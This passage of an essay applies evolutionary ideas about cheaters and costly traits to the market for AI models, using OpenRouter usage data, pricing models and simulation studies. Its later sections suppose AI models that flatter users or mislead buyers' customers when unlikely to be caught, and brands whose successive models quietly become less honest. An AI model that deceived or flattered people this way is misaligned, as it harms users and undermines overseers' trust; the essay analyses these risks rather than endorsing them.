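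Preferential access to a trait's benefits protects the trait less well when some of those benefits leak to others, as happens with the sugar that yeast releases by making invertase. Raj and Saini (2024), in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, mixed producers with an equal number of non-producers that could not grow on table sugar alone. After one day, non-producers made up about 70% of the cells, which implies that producers had a disadvantage of about 13% per generation. On glucose or fructose, which need no splitting, neither strain gained on the other.

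Raj and Saini then moved 1% of each culture to fresh medium every day for 200 generations. In all six lines, producers recovered to about 70%. They probably did so by taking in more of the sugar before it drifted away, since producers in every line had duplicated stretches of DNA containing genes for sugar transporters. Producers that evolved alone improved by a similar amount, so the change did not require competition from non-producers. Invertase production persisted in the mixed cultures, probably because producers shared less of the benefit.

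### Traits that come with something useful

A trait that brings no benefit may still spread if the same mutation does something useful. Ducrocq, Laporte and Daignan-Fornier (2026), in *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity*, call such a trait a passenger phenotype. They studied yeast that lacks a working copy of the gene *ACE2*. Without it, daughter cells fail to separate from their mothers, so the yeast grows in clumps known as snowflakes.

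The researchers mixed equal numbers of yeast clumps and single cells, let them grow until the food ran out, and moved a thousandth of the culture to fresh medium every two days. After more than 100 generations, neither form had become more common. But when both strains also lacked *CLN3*, a gene that helps resting cells start dividing again, the clumping strain quickly took over.

The clumping yeast's advantage came from restarting sooner when food returned. In cultures that never ran out of food, it had no advantage over at least 70 generations. Extending each cycle from two days to five, which lengthened the period of starvation, increased its advantage.

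Two further experiments showed that clumping itself did not cause the faster restart. In the first, researchers left *ACE2* intact but deleted five genes for enzymes that separate the cells. The resulting clumps restarted no faster than single cells. In the second, they used sound waves to break up clumps that lacked *ACE2*, and the separated cells still restarted faster than ordinary ones. *ACE2* normally restrains another gene, *KSS1*, which helps to start cell division. Without *KSS1*, the advantage disappeared. Clumping had therefore spread as a side effect of a mutation that sped up the restart.

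Clumping was neutral in ordinary yeast, so the experiment does not establish that a link can preserve a costly trait. Suppose clumping reduced growth by 2% a generation and the faster restart increased it by 5%. Clumping yeast would still outgrow ordinary yeast by 3%. But a mutant with a more active *KSS1* and a working *ACE2* might get the faster restart without forming clumps. It would outgrow the clumping strain by 2% a generation and replace it.

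The monkeyflowers on the copper mine are a natural example of such a link. When some of them cross with plants from elsewhere, their offspring die. Early research suggested that a single gene caused both these deaths and copper tolerance. *Indirect Evolution of Hybrid Lethality Due to Linkage with Selected Locus* instead attributes the spread of the lethal gene to its position near the tolerance gene on the chromosome. Neighbouring genes are usually inherited together but occasionally separate, so this kind of link delays the loss of a harmful trait but does not rule it out.

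Biologists disagree about how much links of this kind help cooperation. Dos Santos, Ghoul and West (2018) found in models and simulations that linking cooperation to a private benefit preserves cooperation only if the link cannot evolve (*Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture*). A permanent link would preserve any trait, cooperative or not. *Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups* reaches a more favourable conclusion, as its title indicates.

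Some evidence suggests that cooperative genes have more ties to other traits. *Cooperation loci are more pleiotropic than private loci* examined genes that the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* controls through chemical signals between cells. On three measures, the genes for cooperation tended to affect more traits than those with private benefits. In other sets of genes, only one comparison showed the same pattern. The pattern might mean that ties protect cooperation, but dos Santos and colleagues point out that cooperation could instead favour the evolution of ties.

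### What island birds lose

The clearest examples of lineages that survive but lose a trait come from refuges. More than 1,000 separate lineages of island birds have lost flight, according to *Predictable evolution toward flightlessness in volant island birds* (Wright, Steadman and Witt, 2016). Flight muscles take a lot of energy to maintain, and a bird on an island with few predators has less need for a rapid take-off.

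Wright and colleagues measured bird skeletons from 366 populations on 80 islands in the Pacific and Caribbean. They estimated the size of the flight muscles from the keel of the breastbone and compared it with the length of a leg bone. Birds had smaller flight muscles and longer legs on islands with fewer species of birds of prey and no native mammals that hunted birds. These two measures of predation accounted for about half the variation in flight muscle size relative to leg length, while island area alone accounted for 28%. But islands with few birds of prey also had few other land birds, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effects of predators and competitors.

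Most island birds can still fly, often because they need to fly to feed. No hummingbird or kingfisher species is flightless. Yet the trend towards smaller flight muscles appeared in all nine families in the study, including these two. These birds need flight to occupy their niche, but this takes less muscle than escaping quickly from a hawk.

A refuge may need to last a long time for a trait to disappear completely. *Rapid loss of flight in the Aldabra white-throated rail* estimates that this bird, from an atoll in the Indian Ocean, lost flight in less than 130,000 years, one of the fastest such losses on record.

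Losing the trait can then leave the lineage dependent on its refuge. People brought rats and pigs to many islands that had no native mammals, and birds that could not fly were easy prey. *Shared traits underlie prehistoric bird extinctions on continents and islands* found that flightlessness significantly influenced which island birds died out. A dataset for *Anthropogenic extinctions conceal widespread evolution of flightlessness in birds* (2020) combines living birds with 581 species that humans drove to extinction. Including the extinct species raises the total number of species by only 5% but quadruples the number of flightless ones.

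### Functions that neighbours supply

A lineage can also lose a trait it still needs if its neighbours supply the benefit. In *The Black Queen Hypothesis*, Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012) proposed that microbes tend to lose any costly function whose benefits leak to others, as long as enough of their neighbours continue to perform it. The name refers to the queen of spades in Hearts, a card players usually try to avoid.

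Morris and colleagues' main example is *Prochlorococcus*, an abundant photosynthetic bacterium of the open ocean. Sunlight produces hydrogen peroxide in seawater, and within hours sterile seawater can accumulate enough to kill a pure culture. Many related bacteria destroy peroxide with an enzyme that contains iron, but none of the *Prochlorococcus* genomes they examined had the gene for it. Peroxide passes easily through cell membranes, so other microbes that destroy it to protect themselves also remove it from the water around them. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* reports that even its competitors protect it in this way.

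Dropping the enzyme saves *Prochlorococcus* about 0.2% of the iron it needs per cell. If growth rose by the same proportion, the difference would be too small to notice in most experiments. Yet Morris and colleagues calculated that, with this advantage, descendants of a single mutant lacking the enzyme would make up 99% of a world population of 10²⁵ cells in under 125 years.

The loss stops when the saving no longer exceeds the harm. Let k be the rate at which the community removes peroxide and K the rate that mutants need to grow at full speed. If mutants cannot survive without this help and their growth rises in proportion to it, a shortage reduces their growth by a fraction

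C = (K − k)/K.

With a saving of 0.2%, mutants increase relative to their ancestors as long as k is more than 99.8% of K. The community then continues to remove peroxide, but only at about the minimum it needs.

Mutants that have lost the function coexist with their ancestors if the ancestors are the only helpers. If unrelated species provide enough help, the mutants displace their ancestors, and the function survives only in those other species. Morris and colleagues suggest that the remaining helpers may just be the slowest to lose it.

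The evidence that *Prochlorococcus* lost the enzyme comes from comparing the genes of living species, since nobody observed the loss directly. But *The Constructive Black Queen hypothesis* notes that the same kind of dependence has since evolved in laboratory cultures.

### Cheaters in a fungus

Whether an imitator can live off its neighbours depends partly on how completely they share. The fungus *Neurospora crassa* grows as a network of threads that can fuse with neighbouring networks. Nuclei, which carry the genes, move through the shared network, so a nucleus that contributes little to growth can still get into many of the spores.

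*Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* compared eight lines of an ordinary strain with eight lines of a mutant that cannot fuse. In the mutant, each spore grew into a separate colony of genetically identical nuclei. Twice a week, the researchers moved 1% of the spores to fresh medium. After 31 transfers, or about 205 generations, spore yield had fallen significantly in all eight ordinary lines, to about a third of its original level on average. It had not changed significantly in the lines that could not fuse.

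The cheaters grew badly on their own. Two of them produced about 1/7 and 1/64 as many spores as the original strain. But when the researchers mixed the cheaters with nine times as many cells of the original strain, most increased relative to it, mainly by reducing its yield. The researchers also tested two cheaters against a strain that the cheaters could not fuse with, and neither had a significant advantage.

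| | Lines with low-yield types | Their share after 31 transfers | Their share after 41 transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonies could fuse | 8 of 8 | 15% to 87% | 5% to 100% |
| Colonies could not fuse | 3 of 8 | 4% to 48% | 10% to 53% |

Preventing fusion limited cheating but may not have stopped it. Low-yield types appeared in three lines where fusion was prevented, and their share rose in all three, perhaps because they fed on enzymes that leaked from their neighbours. The researchers did not test whether these types had a competitive advantage.

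Where colonies could fuse, the cheaters' share fell in six of the eight lines over the last ten transfers. In one of these lines, the cheater had an advantage when it made up 10% of the mixture and a disadvantage at 90%, so cooperators could recover. In another line, the cheater had an advantage at every proportion tested, and by transfer 41 all 491 sampled colonies were cheaters. The conditions were the same, so whether cooperation survived depended on which cheater happened to arise.

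### What slows the loss

A variant that reduces or drops the costly trait must arise before it can spread, and chance eliminates most new variants while they are still rare. In a standard model, a variant with a 5% advantage has roughly a 10% chance of becoming established. If one birth in a million produces such a variant, a successful one arises about every ten generations in a population of a million, and about every 10,000 generations in a population of a thousand.

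If copying errors become ten times rarer, a variant without the trait takes ten times as long to appear. Copying an AI model's weights exactly prevents almost all accidental variants, although retraining can create new ones. Faithful copying within a lineage also does not stop an imitator that comes from another lineage.

Small populations produce fewer variants, but they can lose traits by accident. Morris and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers reduced populations of *Salmonella* to a single cell each day. The bacteria lost many genes, often to their detriment, because whatever mutations that cell carried passed to the whole population. Selection was more effective in *E. coli* populations reduced to about five million cells each day, where the same deletion arose independently in 12 lines and gave the cells carrying it an advantage of about 1%.

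Newcomers that still have the trait can also replenish it. Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) modelled a Mexican fish with sighted populations in surface waters and blind ones in caves in *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*. If eyes were no disadvantage in the dark, only mutation and chance would remove them. At a rate of one mutation per million gene copies per generation, mutation would take about 690,000 generations to disable half the copies of a gene for sight.

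Cartwright and colleagues' equations can be used to calculate how much immigration would preserve sight. Suppose the version of the gene that causes blindness makes up 1% of copies at the surface. If blindness has no advantage, this version becomes the majority in the cave only if fewer than about one in a million adults there arrives from the surface each generation. If one in a hundred does, blind fish need an advantage of about 4% for the version to become the majority, assuming that one copy of the gene has half the effect of two. For the real caves, Cartwright and colleagues estimate that blindness needed an advantage of at least 0.5%, and perhaps as much as 50%.

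It is still unclear why losing their eyes gave the cave animals an advantage. Eyes use energy, but *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* notes that few studies have checked whether food is scarce in the caves. Another possibility is that genetic changes that improved feeding also damaged the developing eyes. In that case, the eyes' link to a useful trait would have led to their loss instead of preserving them.

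### Could a cheaper imitator occupy the shelter?

A thought experiment can test whether any proposed shelter protects a costly trait. It starts with a few variants that lack the trait but are otherwise identical, placed among the original type. If the variants decline, the shelter protects the trait. If they increase, the second step is to consider a few of the original type among many variants. If the original type then recovers, the trait persists in part of the population, as in most of the fungal lines. If it does not, the shelter protects only the lineage.

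The efficient bacteria in private droplets pass the test, because a faster and more wasteful variant alone in a droplet leaves fewer cells. A guppy that survives because of its rare colour, despite a hidden handicap, fails the test, because a guppy with the same colour and no handicap would survive better.

An imitator sometimes needs only the outward sign of a trait. Hoverflies have the stripes of a wasp but no sting, and the stripes alone deter many birds. Similarly, if buyers of marine insurance judge a sales agent's honesty only by the agent's manner, a dishonest copy with the same manner can take over the honest agent's customers. A copy that misleads buyers will lose their business if they check what it tells them.

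A trait can also weaken in a niche that excludes every variant lacking it, because the imitator may drop only part of the trait. A hummingbird that could not fly would starve on any island, but one with slightly smaller flight muscles might do better than its neighbours.

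## Market niches for AI models and the values they carry

Firms compete for buyers' spending much as species compete for food. Buyers with different needs can keep a weak firm in business, just as a second food can keep a weak species alive. AI models seem to serve different buyers in this way, but a niche that sustains a model does not necessarily sustain the values it carries.

### Room at the edges of a market

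The sociologist Glenn Carroll proposed resource-partitioning theory in 1985 to explain why small firms often multiply in industries that a few large ones dominate. Generalists, which sell to a broad range of buyers, can usually produce more cheaply as they grow, so they compete hardest for the centre of the market, where most buyers are. As the largest generalists drive out the others, buyers with unusual tastes lose suppliers, and specialists can survive by selling to them.

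Suppose beer drinkers' tastes run from 0 to 100, most drinkers are near 50, and each brewery satisfies everyone within 15 points of its beer. Three breweries at 20, 50 and 80 cover all tastes from 5 to 95. If the brewery at 50 drives out the other two, drinkers below 35 and above 65 can no longer find a beer they like. There may be too few of them to interest a mass producer but enough to support several small breweries.

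*Why the microbrewery movement?* (Carroll and Swaminathan, 2000) applied the theory to the United States, where small breweries multiplied while the beer market became more concentrated. Stanford GSB (2002) counts 43 brewing firms in 1983 and more than 1,400 breweries by mid-2000, and mentions the same pattern in airlines, auditing, music recording and newspaper publishing.

Large brewers could make similar beers, but some drinkers also cared who made the beer and how, and they saw a craft-style beer from a mass producer as a pretence. UC Davis' *Research Offers Caution for Craft Breweries* reports that an authentic identity with local customers was a key to success, and that Swaminathan advised successful microbreweries to be cautious about expanding. A brewery that grew might make each bottle cheaper but lose the identity its customers were paying for.

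Small-scale brewing opened a niche among these drinkers, much as copper tolerance let monkeyflowers grow on the mine. A brewery that gave up small-scale brewing would lose these customers. But drinkers who cared only about taste could switch to the mass producer's version, so the niche protected small-scale brewing only to the extent that drinkers cared who made their beer.

### How buyers divide their use of AI models

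Some of the best public data on competing AI models come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of them. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Programming and other technical work made up over 80% of the use of Anthropic's Claude models. Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Google's models had a wider mix of uses that included translation, science and general knowledge.

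Price explained little of the difference in use between models. A 1% lower price was associated with less than 0.1% more use. The study's figures for five models can be rescaled to compare their total use with Claude Sonnet 4's.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Use, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1.94 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.15 | 69 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | $0.39 | 51 |
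| GPT-5 Pro | $34.97 | 0.04 |
| Qwen 2 7B | $0.05 | 0.01 |

GPT-5 Pro was still new, which partly explains its low figure. Qwen 2 7B was the cheapest of the five and was used the least, so a low price alone does not create a niche.

Price matters much more when the products are identical. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied open-weight models, which anyone can download, so many companies sell access to them. When several companies offered the same model, a 1% lower price went with about 1.1% more use. They also found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. Yet open-weight models had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025.

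Demirer and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of the competitors' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. Translation scored nearly 8,000, and programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. The score for all tasks together was significantly lower. Partitioning would produce this pattern. If two tasks were equally common and a different model monopolised each, each task would score 10,000 but the whole market would score 5,000.

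Models do not lead these niches for long. None of the ten most used models in December 2025 had been released as of February that year.

All these figures come from OpenRouter, which Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate handles just under 1% of the market. The data leave out people who use ChatGPT through its own app, and they over-represent programmers. Aubakirova and colleagues also used software to sort prompts by task, based on a sample of about 0.25% of them.

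### What happens when a new model arrives

Economists can study competition by watching what happens when a new product arrives, much as ecologists can measure it by removing a species and watching the others. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked the daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 and looked closely at three launches.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell. Demirer and colleagues later described the substitution as nearly one for one. Fradkin saw no obvious change in the use of rivals such as DeepSeek and GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained users quickly without clearly taking them from other models, which suggests they expanded the market.

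Such comparisons assume that nothing else, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, changed demand at the same time. Rapid growth can also hide competition. OpenRouter's traffic rose from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day during the study, so a model could lose many potential customers while its own use held steady. Similarly, both species of *Paramecium* in Gause's tubes increased until they had used up the spare food.

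The clearest competition in these data is therefore between a model and its successor from the same company. This makes a model's values vulnerable, because the successor can take over most of the older model's niche within weeks, whether or not it shares those values.

Fradkin also found that apps typically used several models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in the programming apps Cline and Roo Code, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and others had substantial shares. Demirer and colleagues' data on individual firms, from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, suggest that an app's mixture may come mostly from customers with different favourites, rather than from each model doing a different part of the work. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of the firms used only one model in a month. Most of the rest gave over 90% of their use to a single model, which the economists interpret as a sign that firms were trying out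 alternatives.

Aubakirova and colleagues report that about 40% of the users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it in the fifth month, a much higher share than among later starters. They suggest that customers who build their systems around the first model to solve their problem have little reason to switch. This inertia can shelter a model after better ones appear, but it only protects the traits those customers rely on, which may not include the model's values.

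### A weaker model at a tenth of the cost

Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on 1 December 2026, is an example of a weaker competitor that may have a niche. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) describes it as part of a race to offer businesses far cheaper AI. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in its own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) puts Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus 5.5's.

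The gap in ability depends on the type of work. In Amazon's results, Ergo scored slightly higher on another coding test, DeepSWE (74% to 71%), but much lower on a test of scientific tasks (21% to 61%).

A simple calculation shows how both models could keep customers. Suppose an attempt costs $1 with Opus and 10 cents with Ergo, and each failure costs the buyer a further f dollars. At the pass rates in Amazon's coding test, the expected cost of a task is

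0.10 + 0.35f with Ergo and 1.00 + 0.15f with Opus.

Ergo is cheaper than Opus if a failure costs less than $4.50. A buyer whose software catches errors automatically would choose Ergo, while one who needs an engineer to find them would choose Opus. Many buyers seem content with less than the best model. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz calculates that 84% of tokens on OpenRouter in 2026 go to models below the state of the art.

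This niche shelters lower capability, which is different from sheltering a costly value. Suppose a second version of Ergo has a scruple that makes it refuse 5% of the tasks the ordinary version would complete. If buyers treat a refusal like any other failure, it fails on about 38% of tasks instead of 35%, and its expected cost per task is about 0.10 + 0.38f. That is more than the ordinary version costs whenever failures cost anything. The low price gives the scrupulous version no advantage, because the ordinary one has the same price. Open weights make the problem worse, because customers can retrain the model on their own data and might remove the scruple.

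### Do buyers pay for restraint?

The scrupulous version could survive if enough buyers valued its refusals. The developer Adam Bien gives a small example in *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, where he compares Opus and Ergo at preparing a web page from a podcast transcript. Opus asked whether to leave out a personal topic the guest had mentioned, while Ergo included it without asking. The job cost $1.04 with Opus and between $0.21 and $0.35 with Ergo, and Bien thought the advantages of Opus were worth the difference.

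But Opus also followed the requested format more closely, produced 32 verified links to Ergo's 20, and suggested improvements to the instructions, so one developer's overall preference doesn't show how much the caution mattered.

The same difficulty affects the larger datasets. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people pay more for models they trust, and that users in finance and health pay a premium because accuracy matters there, but they infer these motives from prices. Accuracy also matters in legal work, yet Demirer and colleagues found that legal users paid an average of only $0.16 per million input tokens, about the same as users paid for translation. Users paid $1.40 for search engine optimisation, which means getting web pages to rank highly. Paying for accuracy also differs from paying for honesty, because a model can give its owner accurate answers and still mislead the owner's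 customers.

Some buyers seem to want less restraint. Roleplay made up about half of the use of open-weight models in the OpenRouter study, and Aubakirova and colleagues attribute part of these models' appeal to weaker content filters. Closed models' share of roleplay fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late in the year, though lower prices may explain some of this shift. People who want unfiltered fiction don't necessarily want to be deceived, so the trend is evidence only against demand for content filters, not against demand for other kinds of restraint.

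A better test would offer buyers two versions of a model that differ in only one value, and vary their prices. Until someone separates values from capability in this way, we can only guess from market shares what buyers will pay for a model's values.

Whether a market rewards a trait may depend on who benefits from it. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out that competition has helped make flying safer. Airlines advertise their safety because passengers care about it, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Passengers have a reason to pay for safety because their own lives depend on it.

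A sales agent that refuses to mislead people mainly benefits the people it talks to, while the company that runs it loses the sale. Yeast that makes invertase is in a similar position, since it persists only if it keeps enough of the sugar it releases. A value should be easier to sell if it benefits whoever pays for the model. If it mostly benefits others, it may need laws that make leaving it out expensive, or buyers who care about the people it benefits.

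### When models behave alike

Even a distinctive value gives a model little shelter if buyers see competing models as interchangeable. Bien found that two models produced similar results in many ways. Both chose the same title and identified the same five people, and in both runs a reviewing program flagged the same metaphor.

*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) gives several reasons why models might behave alike. Leading developers train on much of the same data and use similar architectures and related methods of alignment, the training that shapes a model's conduct. The paper also cites early evidence that models make more uniform shopping choices than people do. But models that choose the same products may still differ in how they write code or how honest they are.

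If AI models became nearly interchangeable, small disadvantages would matter more. In the two-species model with an overlap of 0.95, the weaker competitor persists only if its fitness is within about 5% of the stronger one's. Nobody has measured this overlap for AI models, but buyers did not treat them as interchangeable in early 2025. Fradkin notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept its users at $3 per million tokens, although Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73% on a coding benchmark where Claude scored 60%. Customers may have noticed qualities that the benchmark didn't measure, or stayed because of the brand or because their tools worked better with Claude.

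Similarity between models could also protect a value for a while. If every leading model has the same scruple, none loses business to another because of it until a competitor drops it.

AI shopping agents could weaken niches from the demand side. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* cites evidence that these agents concentrate their purchases on a few popular products, and that updating them can shift market shares substantially. In the beer example, if all the agents ordered beer near 50, a brewery at 10 would be ruined, even if some of their users would have liked its beer. An AI model that relies on a minority of scrupulous buyers would face the same danger if those buyers let agents choose their models.

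### The domestication argument

Whether buyers will favour models with good values is part of a wider dispute about how selection will shape AI. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection and that competition would favour selfish and power-seeking ones.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet these conditions but reject the conclusion. Dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many gentle, obedient breeds, because people often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Blind selection tends to favor animals that put their own survival and offspring first, while domestication favors the traits breeders want.

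By this standard, current AI is domesticated. People decide which systems to build and release, and they can reject those that seem selfish or deceitful. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich think AI can stay domesticated in a competitive market, where consumer preferences, regulation and liability influence which products succeed.

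They do not claim that domesticated systems are safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Breeders also don't need to understand what they are changing. They altered crops long before anyone knew about DNA, and some varieties of potato turned poisonous. A developer that selects models for sales could likewise lose their honesty without knowing it.

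Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* argues that satisfied customers help a line of AI models "reproduce" by paying for the next generation. This rewards usefulness but also sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Military buyers would reward obedience and, in some cases, effectiveness at killing. The post still judges the pressures on AI models to be "relatively benign" and sees the main danger in the people who might misuse obedient systems.

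Sycophancy is a problem even for values that benefit the buyer. A writer may learn more from an assistant that criticises a weak draft but renew the subscription to one that praises it. Honesty then costs the developer revenue, even though the customer would be better off with it. The airline comparison is less reassuring here because bad advice, unlike a crash, is often easy to miss.

The domestication argument therefore doesn't settle whether values that put a model at a competitive disadvantage will survive. If buyers prefer honesty and can recognise it, an honest model gains customers and its honesty is no longer a disadvantage. If they prefer flattery, human control over which models are reproduced will remove honesty, perhaps faster than blind selection would. If buyers differ, an honest model might find a niche among those who want one, provided they can tell it from an imitation.

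### Can a competitor copy a good reputation?

Suppose a company has a reputation for honest models, and some buyers pay extra for them. We can apply the test of the cheaper imitator by asking what would happen if a model with the same reputation misled people whenever it was unlikely to be caught.

Let the deception raise monthly revenue by a fraction g. Each month there is a chance q that buyers discover it, and discovery costs the company L months of revenue. Deception pays on average if

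g > qL.

If deceiving buyers raises a company's revenue by 5% and discovery costs it two years of revenue, deception pays only when the chance of discovery is below about 0.2% a month. If buyers forgive the company after two months, deception pays at any monthly chance below 2.5%. Reputation protects honesty only if buyers are likely enough to discover deception and punish it severely enough.

Microbreweries had an advantage over AI companies because a drinker can find out who brewed a beer and visit the brewery. A model's honesty may show only in rare situations, so a buyer who sees a few good answers learns little about the model's other answers. Buyers may trust a company's name because they cannot easily check its models.

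A company's own next model is best placed to imitate a model known for honesty. It inherits the brand and many of the old model's customers, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. If it is slightly less honest than its predecessor and earns slightly more, the company has a reason to build on it. If this happens over several releases, the brand could keep its reputation for honesty long after its models have stopped being honest.

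The second half of the test puts a few honest models among many imitators. If buyers have learned to distrust every claim of honesty, companies cannot charge more for honest models, and the number of these models will not recover unless the companies can prove that they are honest. One way would be to promise compensation for every misleading answer. Suppose an honest model misleads a buyer in 1 of every 10,000 jobs, an imitator in 1 of every 100, and the promised payment is $50. If buyers catch every misleading answer, the promise costs the honest model's company half a cent per job and the imitator's company 50 cents. But if they catch only one in a hundred, it costs the imitator's company just half a cent per job, and deception is still profitable if it earns more than that.

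## Experiments with programs and language-model agents under selection

Experimenters can separate a model's values from its ability, which is rarely possible with market data. In a simulation, they can make two types of program differ in a single respect and have them compete for thousands of generations under known rewards. Cooperative types have died out in some of these experiments and persisted alongside other types in others. In at least one game, they could make up the whole population if they started out common enough.

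### Self-copying programs in Avida

*Digital Evolution for Ecology Research* (2021) describes Avida, a software world created at Caltech in 1993 in which small programs copy themselves. Copying errors produce mutations, and each new program overwrites an older one, so faster-copying programs spread. A program can also gain extra processor time by performing logical operations on numbers, such as reporting whether two inputs are both 1. The extra time speeds up its copying, much as food speeds up a bacterium's growth.

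In early experiments the supply of these rewards was unlimited, and some types were fitter than others regardless of how common each type was. In 2002, Tim Cooper and Charles Ofria limited the supply. Each program that performed a task used up some of a matching resource, which flowed in at a fixed rate, so a program gained more from a task that few others performed. A stable community of different specialists evolved, although nobody had directly rewarded the programs for being different.

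In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), Chow, Wilke and colleagues varied the supply of nine resources, one for each of nine logical functions, over six orders of magnitude. Each population had 3,000 well-mixed programs and started from an ancestor that could copy itself but perform none of the functions. The number of species, meaning clusters of closely related programs, was highest at intermediate supply, and no run ended with more than six.

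Performing a function takes time that a program could spend copying itself, so it is a costly trait unless the resource makes up for the lost time. Suppose a function slows copying by 5%, and its resource can speed up 300 programs by 5% each. If fewer than 300 programs perform the function, each gains more than it loses and the function spreads. If more than 300 do, each loses more than it gains and the function declines. The number of programs performing it therefore settles near 300, about a tenth of the population. If the resource were so scarce that even a single program performing the function gained less than 5%, the function would disappear. Chow and colleagues found that the dominant programs performed no functions at the lowest resource supply.

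At the highest supply, most functions disappeared for a different reason. The resources for the simplest functions could support the whole population, so rarity no longer raised the reward. The fastest-growing specialist took over, and programs that performed more costly functions could not become established. Extra glucose had a similar effect on the yeast that makes invertase.

At intermediate supply, species increased when rare, and the communities were stable as long as no new mutations arose. With mutation, the communities stayed diverse even as their species were replaced. One new species sometimes displaced two old ones. *Evolving ecosystems can change more than previously thought* (2013) describes Avida communities that ran for 500,000 time steps, about 60,000 generations, and then for another 500,000. The species at the end differed drastically from those at the halfway point.

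Avida rewards a program only for the tasks it completes, so a program that stops performing a logical function loses the reward for it. This protects the functions well against imitators that use fewer resources, whereas a sales agent's honesty has no such automatic check.

### Hundreds of agents that imitate high scorers

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 people who use AI assistants. Each user had one of three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and gave it either a Collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic", or a Selfish one. The model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program, which played 20 rounds of one of three games:

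- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The contributions double, and the whole group shares them equally.
- In the collective-risk game, each player again keeps or gives up one unit, and everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes.
- In the shared-resource game, players harvest a common stock either moderately or intensively, and heavy harvesting can destroy it.

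After each generation, every user compared scores with another randomly chosen user and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user had scored higher. Each user also had a 0.25% chance of switching attitude at random. Willis and colleagues ran each version 100 times for 2,000 generations, with groups of either 4 or 64 players. The table gives averages for the last 100 generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest.

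| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Collective users persisted in every version, partly because of random switching. If both attitudes earned the same, switching alone would keep the average share at 50%, so shares of 40% and 56% suggest only mild selection in either direction. Switching can also sustain an attitude that earns less. When Collective users make up a tenth of the population, more users switch to that attitude than away from it. The net gain in Collective users is 0.2% of the population each generation, enough to balance a disadvantage of about 2.2% per generation. The small shares in groups of 64 may therefore reflect switching alone, without any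 shelter.

In the public goods game, a contributor gets back less in a larger group. Contributions are doubled and shared equally, so a contributor in a group of four gets back half a unit for each unit contributed and loses 0.5. In a group of 64, the contributor gets back 1/32 of a unit and loses 0.97. If the designers had multiplied contributions by five instead of two, a contributor in a group of four would have got back 1.25 units, and contributing would not have been a costly trait.

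Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups also help because some consist entirely of Collective users, who do well together. If half the population is Collective, this happens in one in sixteen groups of four and practically never in groups of 64.

Rarity alone can't shelter players who contribute unconditionally in the collective-risk game, even though the game resembles the snowdrift game in that contributing pays if it brings the group up to the threshold. In a group of four, a player's contribution does this only when exactly one of the other three contributes. If players contribute at random, the chance of that is at most four ninths, so a contribution of one unit returns at most 0.89 units on average. In a group of 64, it returns at most about 0.2. A program that reacts to earlier rounds may do better.

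In the shared-resource game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini (43% Collective and 41% Selfish). Gemini's programs did well in small groups whatever the mix of attitudes, so the Collective attitude put its users at little disadvantage and selection against it was weak.

An attitude also only loosely predicts how a program behaves. In tests of the public goods programs on every possible history of a short game, Claude's Collective programs cooperated 68% of the time and Gemini's 39%. A user who copied another's attitude received a new program written under the same instruction, so the instruction spread through the population rather than any particular program.

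Willis and colleagues caution that their simulated users have no brand loyalty and can switch models freely. The OpenRouter data suggest that real customers often stay with a model, which would slow selection for or against any attitude.

### Large groups and large populations

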